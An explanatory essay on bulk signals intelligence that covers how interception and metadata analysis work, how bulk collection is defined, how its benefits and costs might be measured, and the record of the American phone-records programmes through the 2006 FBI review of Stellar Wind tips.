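# Bulk Signals Intelligence: Its Yield, Its Cost and What Machine Learning Could Change

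## How bulk interception works, from signal to report

Signals intelligence is intelligence drawn from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. The main agency for this work is the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States and the Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) in Britain. *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (2016), which the barrister David Anderson wrote for the British government, lists Germany, France, the Netherlands and Sweden as having detailed laws for such work, and names Russia, China and Israel among the states that conduct similar activities.

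Some interception targets a known person, for example by collecting the calls to and from their phone number. In bulk collection, an agency takes in a large quantity of communications, many or most of them between people it has no interest in, and stores them to search later. The practice became a public controversy in June 2013, when newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had taken from the agency. Governments and their critics have argued ever since about whether it yields enough usable intelligence to justify the money, staff time and loss of privacy.

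The clearest public model of the process is in *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015), a report by the US National Academies that Anderson called influential. In January 2014 President Obama had asked whether software could let the agencies rely less on bulk collection, and a committee that included computer scientists, lawyers and former intelligence officials spent five months on the question. The committee had no mandate to judge whether bulk collection is worthwhile. It based its examples largely on NSA briefings, and the three civil liberties groups it asked for comments sent none. The report is therefore good evidence of how the process works but weak evidence of how often it succeeds.

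### One call through the process

Suppose someone in Lyon phones a number in Yemen and talks for four minutes. Whether an agency takes notice depends first on policy makers, who set intelligence priorities and review them at least once a year. The NSA then designs its collection to serve several priorities at once, because a separate mechanism for each target would cost too much.

The first technical step is extraction. Equipment somewhere along the route takes the signal, converts it into a digital stream, and removes the surrounding layers of protocol to reach something usable, such as the audio of a call or the text of an email. The Lyon call shares its fibre or radio channel with many others, so the equipment has to examine every passing item to pick out any one of them.

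A filter then compares each item with a selector, a search term such as a phone number, an email address or a keyword. American officials usually call the term a "discriminant" at this stage. The test has to be simple enough to run while the traffic flows past. The committee's examples include calls between one American number and Somalia, all calls from France to Yemen, and every search-engine query containing the word "sarin". The Lyon call would match a selector for all French calls to Yemen. The filter would also keep it if the agency set no selector, since it would then keep everything.

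Items that pass go into a government database, and the equipment discards the rest within minutes or hours. The National Academies committee counts an item as collected only when it enters the database. Others disagree, and the choice of definition affects any count of how many people a programme touches. On one view, the intrusion begins as soon as the equipment captures the signal. At the other extreme, David Kris, a former head of national security at the US Justice Department, cites a leaked draft report by the NSA's inspector general in *On the Bulk Collection of Tangible Things* (2014). According to the draft, which the government had not authenticated when Kris wrote, the agency once took the position that it did not "acquire" a communication until someone picked it out, for instance by searching the database. On that reading, an agency could store everyone's records but have acquired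 very few of them.

The stored item may be content, which is what people said or wrote, or metadata, which is data about the communication. For a phone call, the metadata are the two numbers, the time and the duration. For an email, they include the addresses, the time of sending and the network addresses of the mail services. The subject line counts as content. No standard list exists, so American courts specify the elements each time. According to Kris, the order Snowden leaked also covered the numbers that identify a SIM card and a handset, but excluded subscribers' names, addresses and financial information.

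Analysis starts when someone queries the store. In a counterterrorism case, the analyst usually begins with a seed, an identifier such as a phone number that other intelligence has linked to a possible threat, and looks for other identifiers that have been in contact with it. The committee printed some invented call records to illustrate this. In one example, a number with a Boston area code calls a Virginia number for three minutes and 41 seconds. Nineteen seconds after that call ends, the Virginia number calls another one nearby for just over a minute, which could mean that the first caller was passing a message through an intermediary. Another record can be identified as a pizza order because a telephone directory lists the called number as a pizza shop. Directory lookups like this also limit how much leaving names out of metadata protects people.

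Analysts combine these results with other sources, and they can set up standing queries that run every day and report new activity by current targets. They send their conclusions in a report to other analysts or to policy makers, who may or may not act on it. American agencies normally hide the identity of any US citizen or resident in a report until a reader asks for it and gives a valid reason. If the Lyon call got this far, it is perhaps one line of supporting evidence in a report about someone else.

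### Three uses of stored metadata

The NSA told the committee that three techniques account for most of its use of metadata. One of them, contact chaining, traces a target's contacts, then those contacts' contacts, with each step called a hop. In one scenario, based on a 2013 CBS television report, the government has identified a network of Somali pirates. An analyst displays every number in touch with target A over the previous 18 days, does the same for target B, and finds three unknown numbers in contact with both. One of the three, C, has also been in touch with other known pirates and may link two groups. The analyst also rules out many contacts as worthless, such as a car mechanic or an IT help desk.

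Contact chains grow quickly with each hop. If every number had 50 contacts and none overlapped, one seed would lead to 50 numbers at the first hop, 2,500 at the second and 125,000 at the third. Real contacts overlap a good deal, so the true figures are lower, but this growth is why the number of permitted hops became a political question. In January 2014 Obama cut the limit for domestic telephone records from three hops to two.

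The second technique finds a target's new identifiers. People who expect surveillance change phones and email accounts. The National Academies committee imagined a cyber-criminal who moves to a small internet provider known for resisting government surveillance. The government gets a court order for the provider's email metadata in bulk, and analysts look for an address that writes to the same people as the old one did. The new address is two hops from the old one, through their shared correspondents, and nobody knows in advance that it matters, so the metadata must cover people who are not targets. The search has to keep pace with a target who may change phones daily. Analysts can also watch the target's known correspondents for any new address that contacts them. This means deliberately collecting data on people who are of no interest in themselves, which American law forbids under some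 authorities.

Triage means ranking leads by urgency so that scarce staff see the most important first. An investigation may produce a list of phone numbers or email addresses without names, and analysts check each one against the stored data for links to known targets. For example, the police may have a suspect's email address after a bombing. If collection on that address began only then, information about associates might arrive too slowly to help, and analysts might never find a phone that the suspect used last year and threw away.

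From these hypothetical scenarios, the committee concluded only that all three techniques can use both bulk and targeted data, and that whether bulk data add anything depends on the history of the case. An agency that has watched a group for years may have enough in its targeted files, but bulk data may be the only source when it has little or no such history.

### What counts as bulk

President Obama's *Directive on Signals Intelligence Activities* (White House, 2014) defined bulk collection as the collection of large quantities of signals data that, for technical or operational reasons, are "acquired without the use of discriminants". Anything else is by implication targeted. The National Academies committee pointed out two awkward results of this definition. Filtering on the word "Syria" counts as targeted collection because the word is a discriminant, even though the filter sweeps in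 vast numbers of people of no intelligence value. If an agency instead records everything on a line carrying one individual's traffic, the collection is bulk, since no discriminant was used.

The committee instead defined bulk collection by its outcome. Collection is bulk if "a significant portion of the data collected is not associated with current targets", and otherwise it is targeted. This test makes the "Syria" case bulk and the single line targeted, which matches ordinary usage. It depends on the proportion of data from people outside the target list, not on the total amount collected. The committee admitted that "significant" has no threshold and that the cases form a continuum. In one of its scenarios, a medical research institute hides a weapons programme. Collecting the communications of everyone there might be bulk, since most of the staff are ordinary researchers, yet it intrudes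 far less than collecting on the whole country.

The committee's definition is better for judging yield because it describes what ends up in the store. Under this definition, a large irrelevant share is what makes a programme bulk, so that share alone cannot show that the programme has failed. The word "current" also matters, because some of the people in the store may become targets later, and bulk collection is largely a bet that a few of them will.

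American policy kept the older wording. *Executive Order 14086*, which President Biden signed in 2022, repeats the 2014 definition almost word for word, so filtering on "Syria" still counts as targeted collection. Under the order, agencies must now give priority to targeted collection and may collect in bulk only after determining that targeting cannot reasonably obtain the information. The order also allows signals intelligence in general to serve twelve listed objectives but bulk collection to serve only six, including countering terrorism, espionage and cyberattacks. Both the 2014 policy and Biden's order make an exception for data that an agency collects without selectors and holds briefly to help set up targeted collection. Biden's order is stricter, because the agency may use the data only for the first technical phase and must then delete them.

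The term "bulk" is also ambiguous about who holds the data. Anderson distinguished a broad sense of "bulk power", in which the authorities can get at large quantities of mostly irrelevant data no matter who stores them, from a narrow sense that covers only data the government itself acquires. His example of the broad sense is police access to CCTV footage of a busy street, whether the camera belongs to the council or to a shop. When Congress ended the NSA's own store of domestic phone records, it created a system for querying records that the phone companies hold. The United States thus gave up bulk collection of those records in the narrow sense but kept a bulk power in the broad sense, and Anderson warned readers to interpret talk of America "moving away from bulk" with this in mind.

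### Why agencies keep what they do not yet need

The usual technical explanation for bulk interception is that everyone's traffic now travels together, but this explains only the scanning, not the storage. Investigators could once attach a wire to one landline at the telephone exchange. Now the packets passing between two internet routers may all run through the same fibre, and the calls of every mobile phone in a cell use the same radio channels. The White House cited this mixing as a reason bulk collection picks up people of no intelligence value, and argued that threats hide within the same networks. An agency with a good list of selectors could still scan the whole fibre, keep the few items that match and discard the rest.

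Bulk collection gives analysts access to the past. Suppose that two years after the Lyon call, police abroad arrest a bomb-maker who owned the Yemeni number. If an agency stored the record of the call, an analyst can find the caller in Lyon that afternoon. If nobody did, targeted collection can begin at once, but it will capture only later communications. The bomb-maker will probably make few calls in custody, and the caller in Lyon may have become more guarded since the first call. The National Academies committee thought access to past communications mattered more abroad than at home, because an agency working in a hostile country can rarely interview witnesses or go through official records. It found no software that could fully replace bulk collection for this purpose.

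The argument for bulk collection is strongest where the past event was unique or the threat is imminent. It weakens where a newly found target goes on communicating in the same way, since targeted collection catches up within days or weeks. Part of the history may also survive in the agency's targeted files or a phone company's billing records. A bulk store can have gaps too, because the agency may have tapped the wrong channel or the record may have passed its deletion date, which for the American domestic phone records came after five years. Critics say that bulk data overwhelm analysts with irrelevant material. The committee replied that even a clever search cannot find information that was never collected, though it granted that collecting more may burden analysts and still miss what they need.

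Some uses of bulk interception have little to do with finding individuals. Agencies sample several channels to learn which ones carry useful traffic before deciding where to collect. They compile something like a telephone directory for a foreign ministry or an army. They also study traffic statistically for signs of an army's morale, or of health and farming conditions that a government misreports. Successes of this kind are harder to count than foiled plots.

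### Three kinds of programme, and their size

Much of the public argument conflates programmes that work differently. One is the American collection of domestic telephone records, which is bulk collection on any of the definitions above. According to Kris, the leaked 2013 order required a subsidiary of a US telecommunications company to give the NSA, every day for about 90 days, the metadata of all calls with at least one end in the United States, including local calls. It did not cover the content of calls, or calls that both began and ended abroad. The programme had begun in October 2001 on presidential authority, and a special court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, took over authorising it in May 2006.

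Another form of bulk collection is the interception of foreign communications as they cross cables and other links, which Britain calls bulk interception. It can take content as well as metadata, and the agency has to extract and filter the traffic itself instead of receiving records from a phone company. How far an operation is bulk in the committee's sense depends on the selectors. If the filter passes only the calls of known targets, the stored data is targeted, even though the equipment has scanned everybody's calls.

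American agencies also obtain communications from internet and telephone companies under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008. The NSA picks targets who are not Americans and whom it reasonably believes to be abroad, then compels the companies to supply their communications, including the content. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the rules once a year but does not examine each target. The NSA has called the program its most significant tool against terrorism. Although the program is large, it is targeted, because every item is collected through a chosen target. It still gathers messages from anyone who writes to a target, including many people of no interest.

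Public figures on the phone records show that an agency can store far more data than it uses. In 2008 *Newsweek* reported that the NSA had gathered the call and email records of tens of millions of Americans between September 2001 and March 2004. Kris quotes this claim without vouching for it. A review group that Obama appointed wrote in December 2013 that the programme took in only a small percentage of the companies' phone metadata. Both statements can be true, since the companies' records are enormous. In 2012, according to a government paper that the National Academies committee cites, fewer than 300 identifiers met the legal standard of suspicion and served as seeds for searches. Analysts could at that time follow a chain of up to three hops from each seed, so they could reach the records of far more than 300 people, though very likely still a small part of what the NSA had stored.

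## What counts as benefit and what counts as cost

An agency that uses only a small part of the data it stores may still get good value from storing it, as a household may from a fire extinguisher. Whether it does depends partly on evidence and partly on what an evaluator decides before looking at the evidence, including which results to count, what to assume would have happened without the programme, and which costs to include. Depending on these decisions, the same record can be judged a success or a failure.

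### Units of benefit

Agency heads and politicians often count plots stopped, but the count depends on what they define as a plot. In June 2013 the NSA's director defended the agency's programmes by citing more than fifty cases in which they had helped against terrorism. According to Threatpost, Senator Patrick Leahy answered that the cases "weren't all plots and they weren't all disrupted". In *How to Evaluate Whether the NSA's Telephony Metadata Program Makes Us Safer* (Just Security, 2013), the law professor Ryan Goodman pointed out that the list included a prosecution for funding a foreign terrorist group.

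Goodman still saw value in such cases. He distinguished direct benefit, meaning timely information that foils a particular attack, from indirect benefit, meaning information that weakens a terrorist group or makes attacks less likely in general, and he faulted critics who ignore the indirect kind. But the two should be counted separately, because indirect benefits rarely depend on getting an answer within hours. Speed is the main advantage of having the agency hold the records instead of the phone companies, so only direct benefits make a strong case for letting the agency hold them.

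Counting plots also works badly when plots are rare. A programme that looks only for plots linking foreign groups to people inside the country will have a thin record if few such plots exist, or if other methods catch them first, as Goodman noted in Just Security's *Could the NSA's Telephony Metadata Program Have Prevented 9/11?*

Counting previously unknown suspects comes closer to the purpose of bulk collection. But this count gives a person who sends small sums to a foreign militia the same weight as a bomber. The suspect must also have been unknown to every agency, not just the one that ran the search.

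The number of reports issued is the easiest measure to collect and probably the least informative, because an agency can raise it by writing up weaker material or splitting one finding among several reports. The number of leads opened is also a poor measure of benefit. Each lead takes up investigators' time before it yields anything, so a programme could score very well by producing many bad leads.

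American officials have also claimed credit for ruling out warnings, which they called the "peace of mind" metric. They cited the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013, when phone records helped the government establish quickly that no larger plot involved New York City. Goodman took this seriously, since investigators who can drop a false scenario have more time for the real one. But how much an empty search should reassure them depends on how complete the store is. Suppose investigators see a 10 per cent chance that a bomber has an accomplice in the country. If the store would reveal an accomplice nine times out of ten, an empty search cuts that chance to about 1 per cent. If it would reveal one only three times out of ten, the chance falls to about 7 per cent, and calling off the inquiry would be rash. Obama's review group made this objection to the American phone records, which were far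 from complete.

Intelligence can also be useful without stopping a plot. Landau and Lubin (2020), in *Examining the Anomalies, Explaining the Value*, credited the same records with helping to rank urgent leads, corroborate evidence and trace a new suspect's past contacts.

The benefits of support to diplomacy, cyber defence and military operations are even harder to count. A negotiator who knows the other side's lowest acceptable price may close a deal that would have closed anyway. A convoy changes its route after a warning, and nobody learns whether there was a bomb on the old road. The usual substitute is to ask readers how useful the reports were. Readers know best whether a report changed their minds, but they get the reports free and have little reason to rate them poorly. It is better to ask them whether the information was actionable, meaning that it let someone take, change or drop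 a specific action in time to matter, and which action it was.

The unit used to measure benefit should also fit the programme's purpose. The American phone records programme served counterterrorism, so it is fair to judge it by the plots and suspects it helped uncover. A cable-interception programme that also serves diplomats and armies would score poorly on that test even if it were excellent, so an evaluator needs some evidence of changed decisions in each field it serves. Without that evidence, anyone could justify any programme by listing many purposes for it.

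### What would have happened anyway

Suppose an informant tells the police on Monday that a man is buying chemicals for a bomb, and on Tuesday an intercepted call points to the same man. The police arrest him on Wednesday. The agency can truthfully say that its intercept contributed to the case, but the intercept's counterfactual value, meaning what it added beyond what other sources would have supplied in time, was almost zero. If the informant had kept quiet until Friday and the man had planned his attack for Thursday, the police would have needed the intercept to stop him.

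Suppose informants expose 80 of 100 plots and intercepts independently expose 70. On average, both sources catch 56 plots, intercepts alone catch 14, informants alone catch 24, and 6 get through. An agency that credits the intercepts with 70 successes and an auditor who credits them with 14 could both be correct, but 14 is the right figure for a decision about the intercepts, because informants would have caught the other 56 anyway. In practice the figure might be lower, because careless plotters tend to give themselves away to several sources at once.

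The auditor's figure holds only while the informants stay in place. A treasury that closed both sources because each mostly duplicates the other would miss all 94 plots. The evaluator therefore has to ask what the programme adds to the sources that will remain. For American programmes, outsiders can answer this only in part. The emptywheel blog post *Sucky Assessments of the Phone Dragnet Reveal How Much They're Keeping "Secret"* complains that published assessments of the phone records judge their value poorly, because so much of the wider collection goes undiscussed.

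Evaluators must also choose how much a programme has to add to count as beneficial. Goodman's article in Just Security gives three possible thresholds. The highest is that success would have been impossible without the programme, the middle one is that the programme makes success significantly more likely, and the lowest is that it supplies at least some uniquely valuable information. Readers of official findings need to know which threshold was used, because a finding of "not essential" means only that the programme failed the highest.

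Defenders of a programme with few unique successes argue that duplication has value. Police who doubt their informant may not act until an intercept confirms the story, and a second source is still there if the first is lost. They are right, and an evaluator can allow for this by asking how often investigators would have acted differently, or later, without the intercept.

The other reply is that good intelligence work combines many tools, so the lack of a clear success for any one of them proves little. Marshall Erwin, a former counterterrorism analyst, called this the "synthesis" argument in *Connecting the Dots* (2014). He thought it was partly right but also a way for officials to avoid hard questions about programmes that may not work. He had examined the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway, one of the government's two main examples of the value of the phone records, and found that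 the FBI already had enough information to disrupt the plot when the NSA searched the records.

### The list of costs

Money is the easiest cost to define, but outsiders can rarely establish how much was spent. Agencies keep their budgets secret, and because the same equipment serves several purposes, there is often no correct way to divide its cost among them. One of the few official figures is for the narrower phone-records system that replaced the NSA's bulk store after 2015. Bamzai and Nitze, who sat on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, put its cost at no less than $100 million over its short life, or roughly $25 million a year, in *Statement of Board Members Aditya Bamzai and Jane Nitze*. The money went to the phone companies, to running the system, and to finding and fixing its compliance problems.

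John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, told Marketplace (2015) that the earlier bulk programme cost more than $100 million a year. He had estimated what phone companies spend on gathering and storing billing records and added an amount for the NSA's analysis. That method probably overstates the cost, since the companies would keep many of those records for their own purposes.

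Staff time may cost more than equipment. *Data Collection* (Dempsey, 2021) cites press reports that the FBI, which had to follow up every lead from the phone records, was especially doubtful of the programme because the tips kept leading nowhere. Suppose a programme sends out 2,000 tips a year and each takes two agents one day to close. That is 4,000 working days, or about 18 agents working full-time. Their pay might come to $4 million, but the larger loss is whatever they would have found in that time. Bad tips also add to a heavy workload. *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (Mueller and Stewart, 2014) cites figures from a 2011 book showing that the FBI was following up more than 5,000 terrorism tips a day from all sources.

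Compliance work means checking that analysts search only what the rules allow, reporting errors to a court, and repairing systems that break the rules. This work is expensive, and failures are more expensive still. In 2018 the NSA deleted three years of call records because of what it called "technical irregularities" in the data from phone companies, losing any future value from records it had already paid to collect.

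A large store of records is also a target for theft and misuse. Snowden proved that an insider could carry secrets out of the NSA. An employee might look up a former partner, or a foreign service might copy the whole database. No agency publishes the odds, but if there were a 1 per cent chance each year of a theft that did $2 billion of harm, the expected cost would be $20 million a year. Deleting records sooner lowers that cost because a thief would find less, but it also shortens the period over which analysts can look back.

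### Privacy and self-censorship

People bear some of the privacy cost even if nobody reads their records. In 1979 the US Supreme Court ruled that police did not need a warrant to record the numbers a suspect dialled. Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, writing that unregulated monitoring of calls would disturb "even those with nothing illicit to hide", such as members of unpopular political groups and journalists with confidential sources. He argued that the harm goes beyond individuals' discomfort, because politics and the press suffer when people avoid certain calls. The oversight board quoted him at length in its 2014 report on the NSA's phone records, which the digital-rights group EFF (2014) submitted to a court.

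Lawyers call this a chilling effect, and it is hard to measure because researchers have to detect things that people did not do. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, looked for it in Wikipedia's traffic figures. He took 48 terrorism-related terms from a list that the US Department of Homeland Security had given its analysts for monitoring social media, and collected the monthly views of the English Wikipedia articles closest to them. The terms, all legal to read about, included "al-Qaeda", "car bomb" and "Taliban".

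Penney used an interrupted time series, which fits one trend to the months before an event and another to the months after it, then tests whether the level jumps or the slope changes at the break. His series covered 32 months, with the break at June 2013, when the Snowden stories began. He found a statistically significant immediate drop, followed by a change in the long-run trend. Average monthly views fell by 526,614, according to Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified*. Motherboard's *Snowden's Surveillance Leaks Made People Less Likely to Read About Surveillance* puts the drop at 20 per cent, while *Chilling Effects* (2016), from Citizen Lab, where Penney was a fellow, puts it at nearly 30 per cent. Traffic fell further for topics that people in Penney's online survey said they would consider private.

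That last result is the best reason to believe that fear of surveillance contributed to the fall, since a general loss of interest in terrorism would not obviously affect the most sensitive articles most. But the study has only one break, and other events happened around it. The Boston bombing two months earlier probably sent extra readers to such pages, which would make any later fall look larger. Penney treated wars as outside shocks and compared the articles with other groups, which helps but cannot rule out every other explanation. He also did not track where readers lived, although the United States supplied 43 per cent of English Wikipedia's traffic, according to a press account that Strategic Study India (2016) reposted.

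For an evaluator, the more serious limit is that Penney measured the effect of publicity about surveillance. A secret programme has no chilling effect until it leaks, and then the effect comes all at once. The June 2013 stories also covered several programmes, including targeted ones, so nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to bulk collection.

### Trust at home and abroad

Disclosure also does wider damage. Joel Brenner, a former NSA lawyer, told The Intercept (2015) that he had urged the agency to seek permission from Congress for its secret collection after 2001. He argued that the programme could not stay secret for ever and that disclosure would "create a firestorm and divide the country". He regarded the country's unity behind the agency as a strategic asset. Other officials feared that a public debate would teach adversaries too much. Both sides were concerned about harm from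 disclosure, but Brenner's side allowed for the chance that it would happen anyway.

The clearest cost abroad fell on companies that transfer personal data from Europe. In 2015 and 2020, the European Union's highest court struck down two successive agreements that let companies send such data to the United States, largely because of American surveillance. Biden's 2022 order was part of the American effort to secure a third. Between agreements, thousands of firms faced legal costs and uncertainty that appeared in no intelligence budget. The rulings concerned American surveillance in general, so only part of this cost can be attributed to any one programme.

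### Average and marginal yield

Suppose an agency spends $20 million a year on its best cables and gets 20 useful reports. It then spends another $20 million a year on less promising cables and gets one more. The average useful report now costs about $1.9 million, which might seem acceptable, but the last one cost $20 million. Whether to close the expansion is a separate decision from whether to close the whole programme, and the average can mislead an agency about the expansion.

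Returns usually fall as agencies do more, because they do the most productive things first. Mueller and Stewart cite a study of security in shopping centres, in which encouraging people to report suspicious packages cut the risk of an attack by 60 per cent, while searching bags at the entrances, which costs far more, cut it by 15 per cent. Returns also fall with time, so a good average over ten years can hide that a programme was worthless in the tenth. Landau and Lubin describe how terrorists moved from phone calls to internet applications, which made call records less valuable, and they argue for repeating the evaluation throughout a programme's life.

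An agency's spending choices offer some evidence of marginal yield. When members of Obama's review group asked why the NSA did not extend its phone records to smaller carriers, officials answered "money". Geoffrey Stone, a law professor on the panel, thought an agency that valued the records highly would have paid. Another member, Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, thought the gaps were a reason to expand the collection.

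Stone's inference is reasonable but not decisive, because the returns from contact chaining can rise for a while as more calls are collected. If a store holds a random 30 per cent of all calls, it has a 9 per cent chance of holding both calls in a two-hop chain. At 60 per cent coverage the chance is 36 per cent, so doubling the records quadruples the number of complete chains. A programme with patchy coverage could therefore do badly and still be worth enlarging, but its defenders would need evidence that missing calls, and not a shortage of plots, explained the poor record.

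### A break-even calculation

A break-even calculation shows how much a programme would have to achieve to cover its cost, and leaves the reader to judge whether that is plausible. The economics writer Charles Hooper, in *NSA Surveillance*, describes the expected benefit as the reduction in the probability of an attack multiplied by the value of the damage averted. If a programme costs $25 million a year and the attack would cause $500 million of damage, the programme must cut the yearly probability by 25/500, or 5 percentage points, to break even. That is equivalent to averting one such attack every 20 years.

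Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart applied this method to the whole rise in American domestic counterterrorism spending after 2001, which they put at $75 billion a year. They valued the losses from the Boston bombing, which killed three people, injured hundreds and shut down much of the city's business for days, at $500 million. If the extra spending halved the risk, it would break even only if the country would have suffered 300 attacks on that scale every year without any counterterrorism measures, which they judged implausible.

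A $25 million programme costs one three-thousandth as much, so its break-even points are their figures divided by 3,000. The table shows how often attacks of each size would have to occur without the programme for it to break even, under three assumptions about the share it prevents.

| Attack and estimated loss | Programme prevents all | Programme prevents half | Programme prevents a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
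| Fort Hood shooting, $100 million | every 4 years | every 2 years | every 5 months |
| Boston bombing, $500 million | every 20 years | every 10 years | every 2 years |
| London bombing, $5 billion | every 200 years | every 100 years | every 20 years |
| 9/11, $200 billion | every 8,000 years | every 4,000 years | every 800 years |
| Nuclear bomb at a port, $1 trillion | every 40,000 years | every 20,000 years | every 4,000 years |

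The lower rows show the problem with the method. By this method, a programme that cuts the yearly chance of another 9/11 by one in 8,000 pays for itself, but no record of past cases could confirm or refute so small a number. Mueller and Stewart answered that 9/11 may be an aberration, since it killed about seven times as many people as any other terrorist attack in history. They also noted that Islamist terrorists killed 19 people in the United States in the twelve years after 9/11, and that plotters who hoped to topple buildings mostly had no means of doing it. This evidence makes a small probability reasonable, but it cannot establish whether the probability is one in 1,000 or one in 100,000, and that difference can determine whether a cheap programme is worth its cost.

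Mueller and Stewart addressed the common objection that the worst plots are secret. They thought it unlikely that only the large ones had stayed hidden, since police usually publicise their successes, and a *Washington Post* reporter who asked officials for examples of undisclosed plots received none. They also addressed the objection that security measures deter attacks nobody hears of, replying that there were few plots even in the months after 9/11, before the new measures took effect. This reply is weaker because part of the response, including public vigilance, began at once. Bamzai and Nitze, who thought poorly of the phone-records system, still warned against assuming that the country is safe regardless of its security programmes.

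A study for the Department of Homeland Security proposed counting each death from terrorism at twice the usual value of a life. For 9/11, this would raise the estimated loss by only a tenth, because deaths account for about $20 billion of the $200 billion. Including the wars that followed would raise it enormously. Mueller and Stewart left them out, and observed that the United States had paid for both the wars and the extra counterterrorism.

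If the programme has benefits other than stopping attacks, it needs to stop fewer attacks to break even. If those benefits were worth $10 million a year, it would have to avert a $500 million loss only once every 33 years. Costs that appear in no budget have the opposite effect. Agents' pay adds $4 million to the $25 million, and the expected harm from theft adds $20 million. If each of roughly 330 million Americans would also pay ten cents a year to stay out of the store, that adds another $33 million. The total is then about $82 million a year, and the programme must avert a $500 million loss every six years. These added figures are guesses, but leaving them out treats the costs as zero. An evaluator who counts averting unlikely catastrophes as a benefit ought also to count the unlikely theft of the entire store as a cost.

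Mueller and Stewart reached a similar result for the bulk phone records programme. According to Threatpost, they calculated that it could be cost-effective only if its total cost, including follow-up work and lost privacy, stayed below $33.3 million a year. That is the yearly value of averting a $500 million loss every 15 years.

The calculation also shows that a few years without an averted attack are weak evidence against a programme. Suppose a programme averts one $500 million attack every 20 years on average, at random intervals. The chance that it averts none in any seven-year period is about 70 per cent. Lesser results are then better evidence. A programme able to stop a major plot every 20 years should meanwhile be turning up smaller conspirators and useful contacts, and if investigators cannot name any, the case against it is much stronger.

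Break-even figures are probably most reliable for comparing programmes, because errors about the size or frequency of attacks affect every programme alike. Mueller and Stewart could not settle whether the FBI's $3 billion counterterrorism budget was worthwhile, but they were confident that it did more good than air marshals and full-body scanners, which together cost nearly as much and, in their view, barely reduced the risk.

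### Economic and legal proportionality

When courts judge whether surveillance is proportionate, they decide whether the state may intrude in this way at all, and under what controls. A person keeps their rights even if others benefit. An economic test, by contrast, adds up gains and losses, so a large enough gain can make up for any number of small intrusions.

American law on phone records shows how far apart the two can be. In defending the bulk programme, the government argued that callers have no constitutional privacy interest in records they have shared with a phone company. As Dempsey describes this view, even an enormous number of records raises no constitutional concern, because no single record does. Yet in the break-even calculation, ten cents each from 330 million people came to more than the programme's budget. American courts have also been reluctant to recognise self-censorship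 as an injury. In 2013, three years before Penney published his measurements, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance because it considered the feared harms too speculative.

European human rights law starts instead from the right to privacy. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and correspondence, and a state may interfere with them only in accordance with law, for a legitimate aim, and as far as is "necessary in a democratic society". In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights applied this test to the bulk interception Britain was running when Snowden's documents appeared. The applicants included campaign groups and journalists.

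The court accepted that states may need bulk interception to find threats they do not yet know about. It gave them wide discretion over whether to use it, but much less over how they run it. It divided the process into four stages, from interception to the use of the results, and held that the interference with privacy grows at each one. Economists could use this reasoning to count a greater privacy harm when an analyst reads a message than when a filter scans and discards it.

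Britain lost the case on safeguards. A government minister, rather than an independent body, authorised the warrants. Warrant applications did not have to list the categories of selectors, and analysts did not need prior internal approval to use selectors tied to an identifiable person. The court also found too little protection for journalists' confidential material. These defects have little to do with how many plots the interception stopped, and Britain could fix them without collecting less.

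A programme can therefore pass one test and fail the other. Interception that regularly finds bombers is still unlawful in Europe without independent authorisation, and a carefully supervised programme may find nothing. Dempsey, who served on the American oversight board when it reviewed the phone records, argued that effectiveness should never justify illegal conduct such as torture, but that a programme that intrudes on privacy without working should end even if it is lawful.

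## The American telephone records programmes, 2001 to 2019

Dempsey thought that a lack of results, more than any legal objection, finally ended the collection of American phone records. Few programmes of this kind have had their results examined so closely in public. From October 2001 the NSA collected the records on the president's authority alone, as part of a secret programme code-named Stellar Wind. From May 2006 it collected them under court orders that cited Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress had passed soon after the attacks of September 2001. The USA Freedom Act of 2015 then replaced bulk collection with a narrower system, which the NSA had abandoned by 2019.

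The programme was meant to fix a particular intelligence failure. According to Landau and Lubin, two of the future September 11 hijackers phoned an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from a flat in San Diego. The NSA was listening to the Yemeni phone, but it was a satellite phone, and an eavesdropper on a satellite call usually hears only one end. The agency did not learn until too late that the calls came from San Diego. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director at the time, later argued that searching a store of American phone records for the Yemeni number would have turned up the San Diego number at once.

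He is probably right about the search, but Landau and Lubin point out that officials expected any attack to come overseas, so finding the other end of the call was not a high priority. The Yemeni number was also already known, and the phone companies might have found the same link in their own records if anyone had asked them.

### Stellar Wind's tips

Stellar Wind collected phone and email metadata in bulk, and the content of some calls and emails. Analysts started from foreign phone numbers and email addresses that they linked to terrorists, traced their contacts, and sent the FBI the contacts that were in the United States. Most of these tips were phone numbers one or two hops from a suspect. *Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance Program* (Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, 2009) gives the fullest account of what happened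 to the tips.

An FBI team working at the NSA rewrote the tips without naming their source and sent them to the bureau's field offices. About half the leads that reached Detroit and Seattle were "action" leads, which the office had to investigate. An agent would search government and commercial databases for the subscriber, perhaps interview the subscriber about contacts in certain countries, and report back. To speed this up, headquarters issued more than 500 national security letters, which are demands for customer records that need no judge's approval. It issued them from an administrative file instead of an investigation, which violated FBI policy.

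Secrecy made the leads hard to use. Agents were not told how often two numbers had been in touch, or who else might use the foreign phone. One supervisor complained that headquarters had turned field offices into "insurance carriers", which had to check every number in case one mattered. Interviews in Seattle revealed one source of false leads. Several people had received calls from relatives abroad who had no home phone and used a prepaid service at a local shop. The shop's customers all shared the same number, and a terrorism suspect may have been one of them.

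For three years nobody could tell how often the tips were useful, because the FBI did not require field offices to report results until October 2004. An FBI unit chief recalled that field offices gave the NSA little feedback beyond "You're sending us garbage." Valerie Caproni, the bureau's general counsel, tried to assess the programme in early 2004 but found she could not do so meaningfully.

In December 2005 *The New York Times* revealed part of the programme, and FBI officials needed figures for Congress. In January 2006 about 30 counterterrorism analysts spent a week reviewing a random sample of the tips, which were phone numbers and email addresses, that the NSA had sent the FBI since 2001. They counted a tip as "significant" if it led to the identification of a terrorist, the deportation of a suspected terrorist, or the recruitment of an informant who could report on terrorists. A tip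 that only led an office to open an investigation did not count. A colleague who knew the programme and then the head of the unit checked each positive finding. The analysts judged 1.2 per cent of the tips significant.

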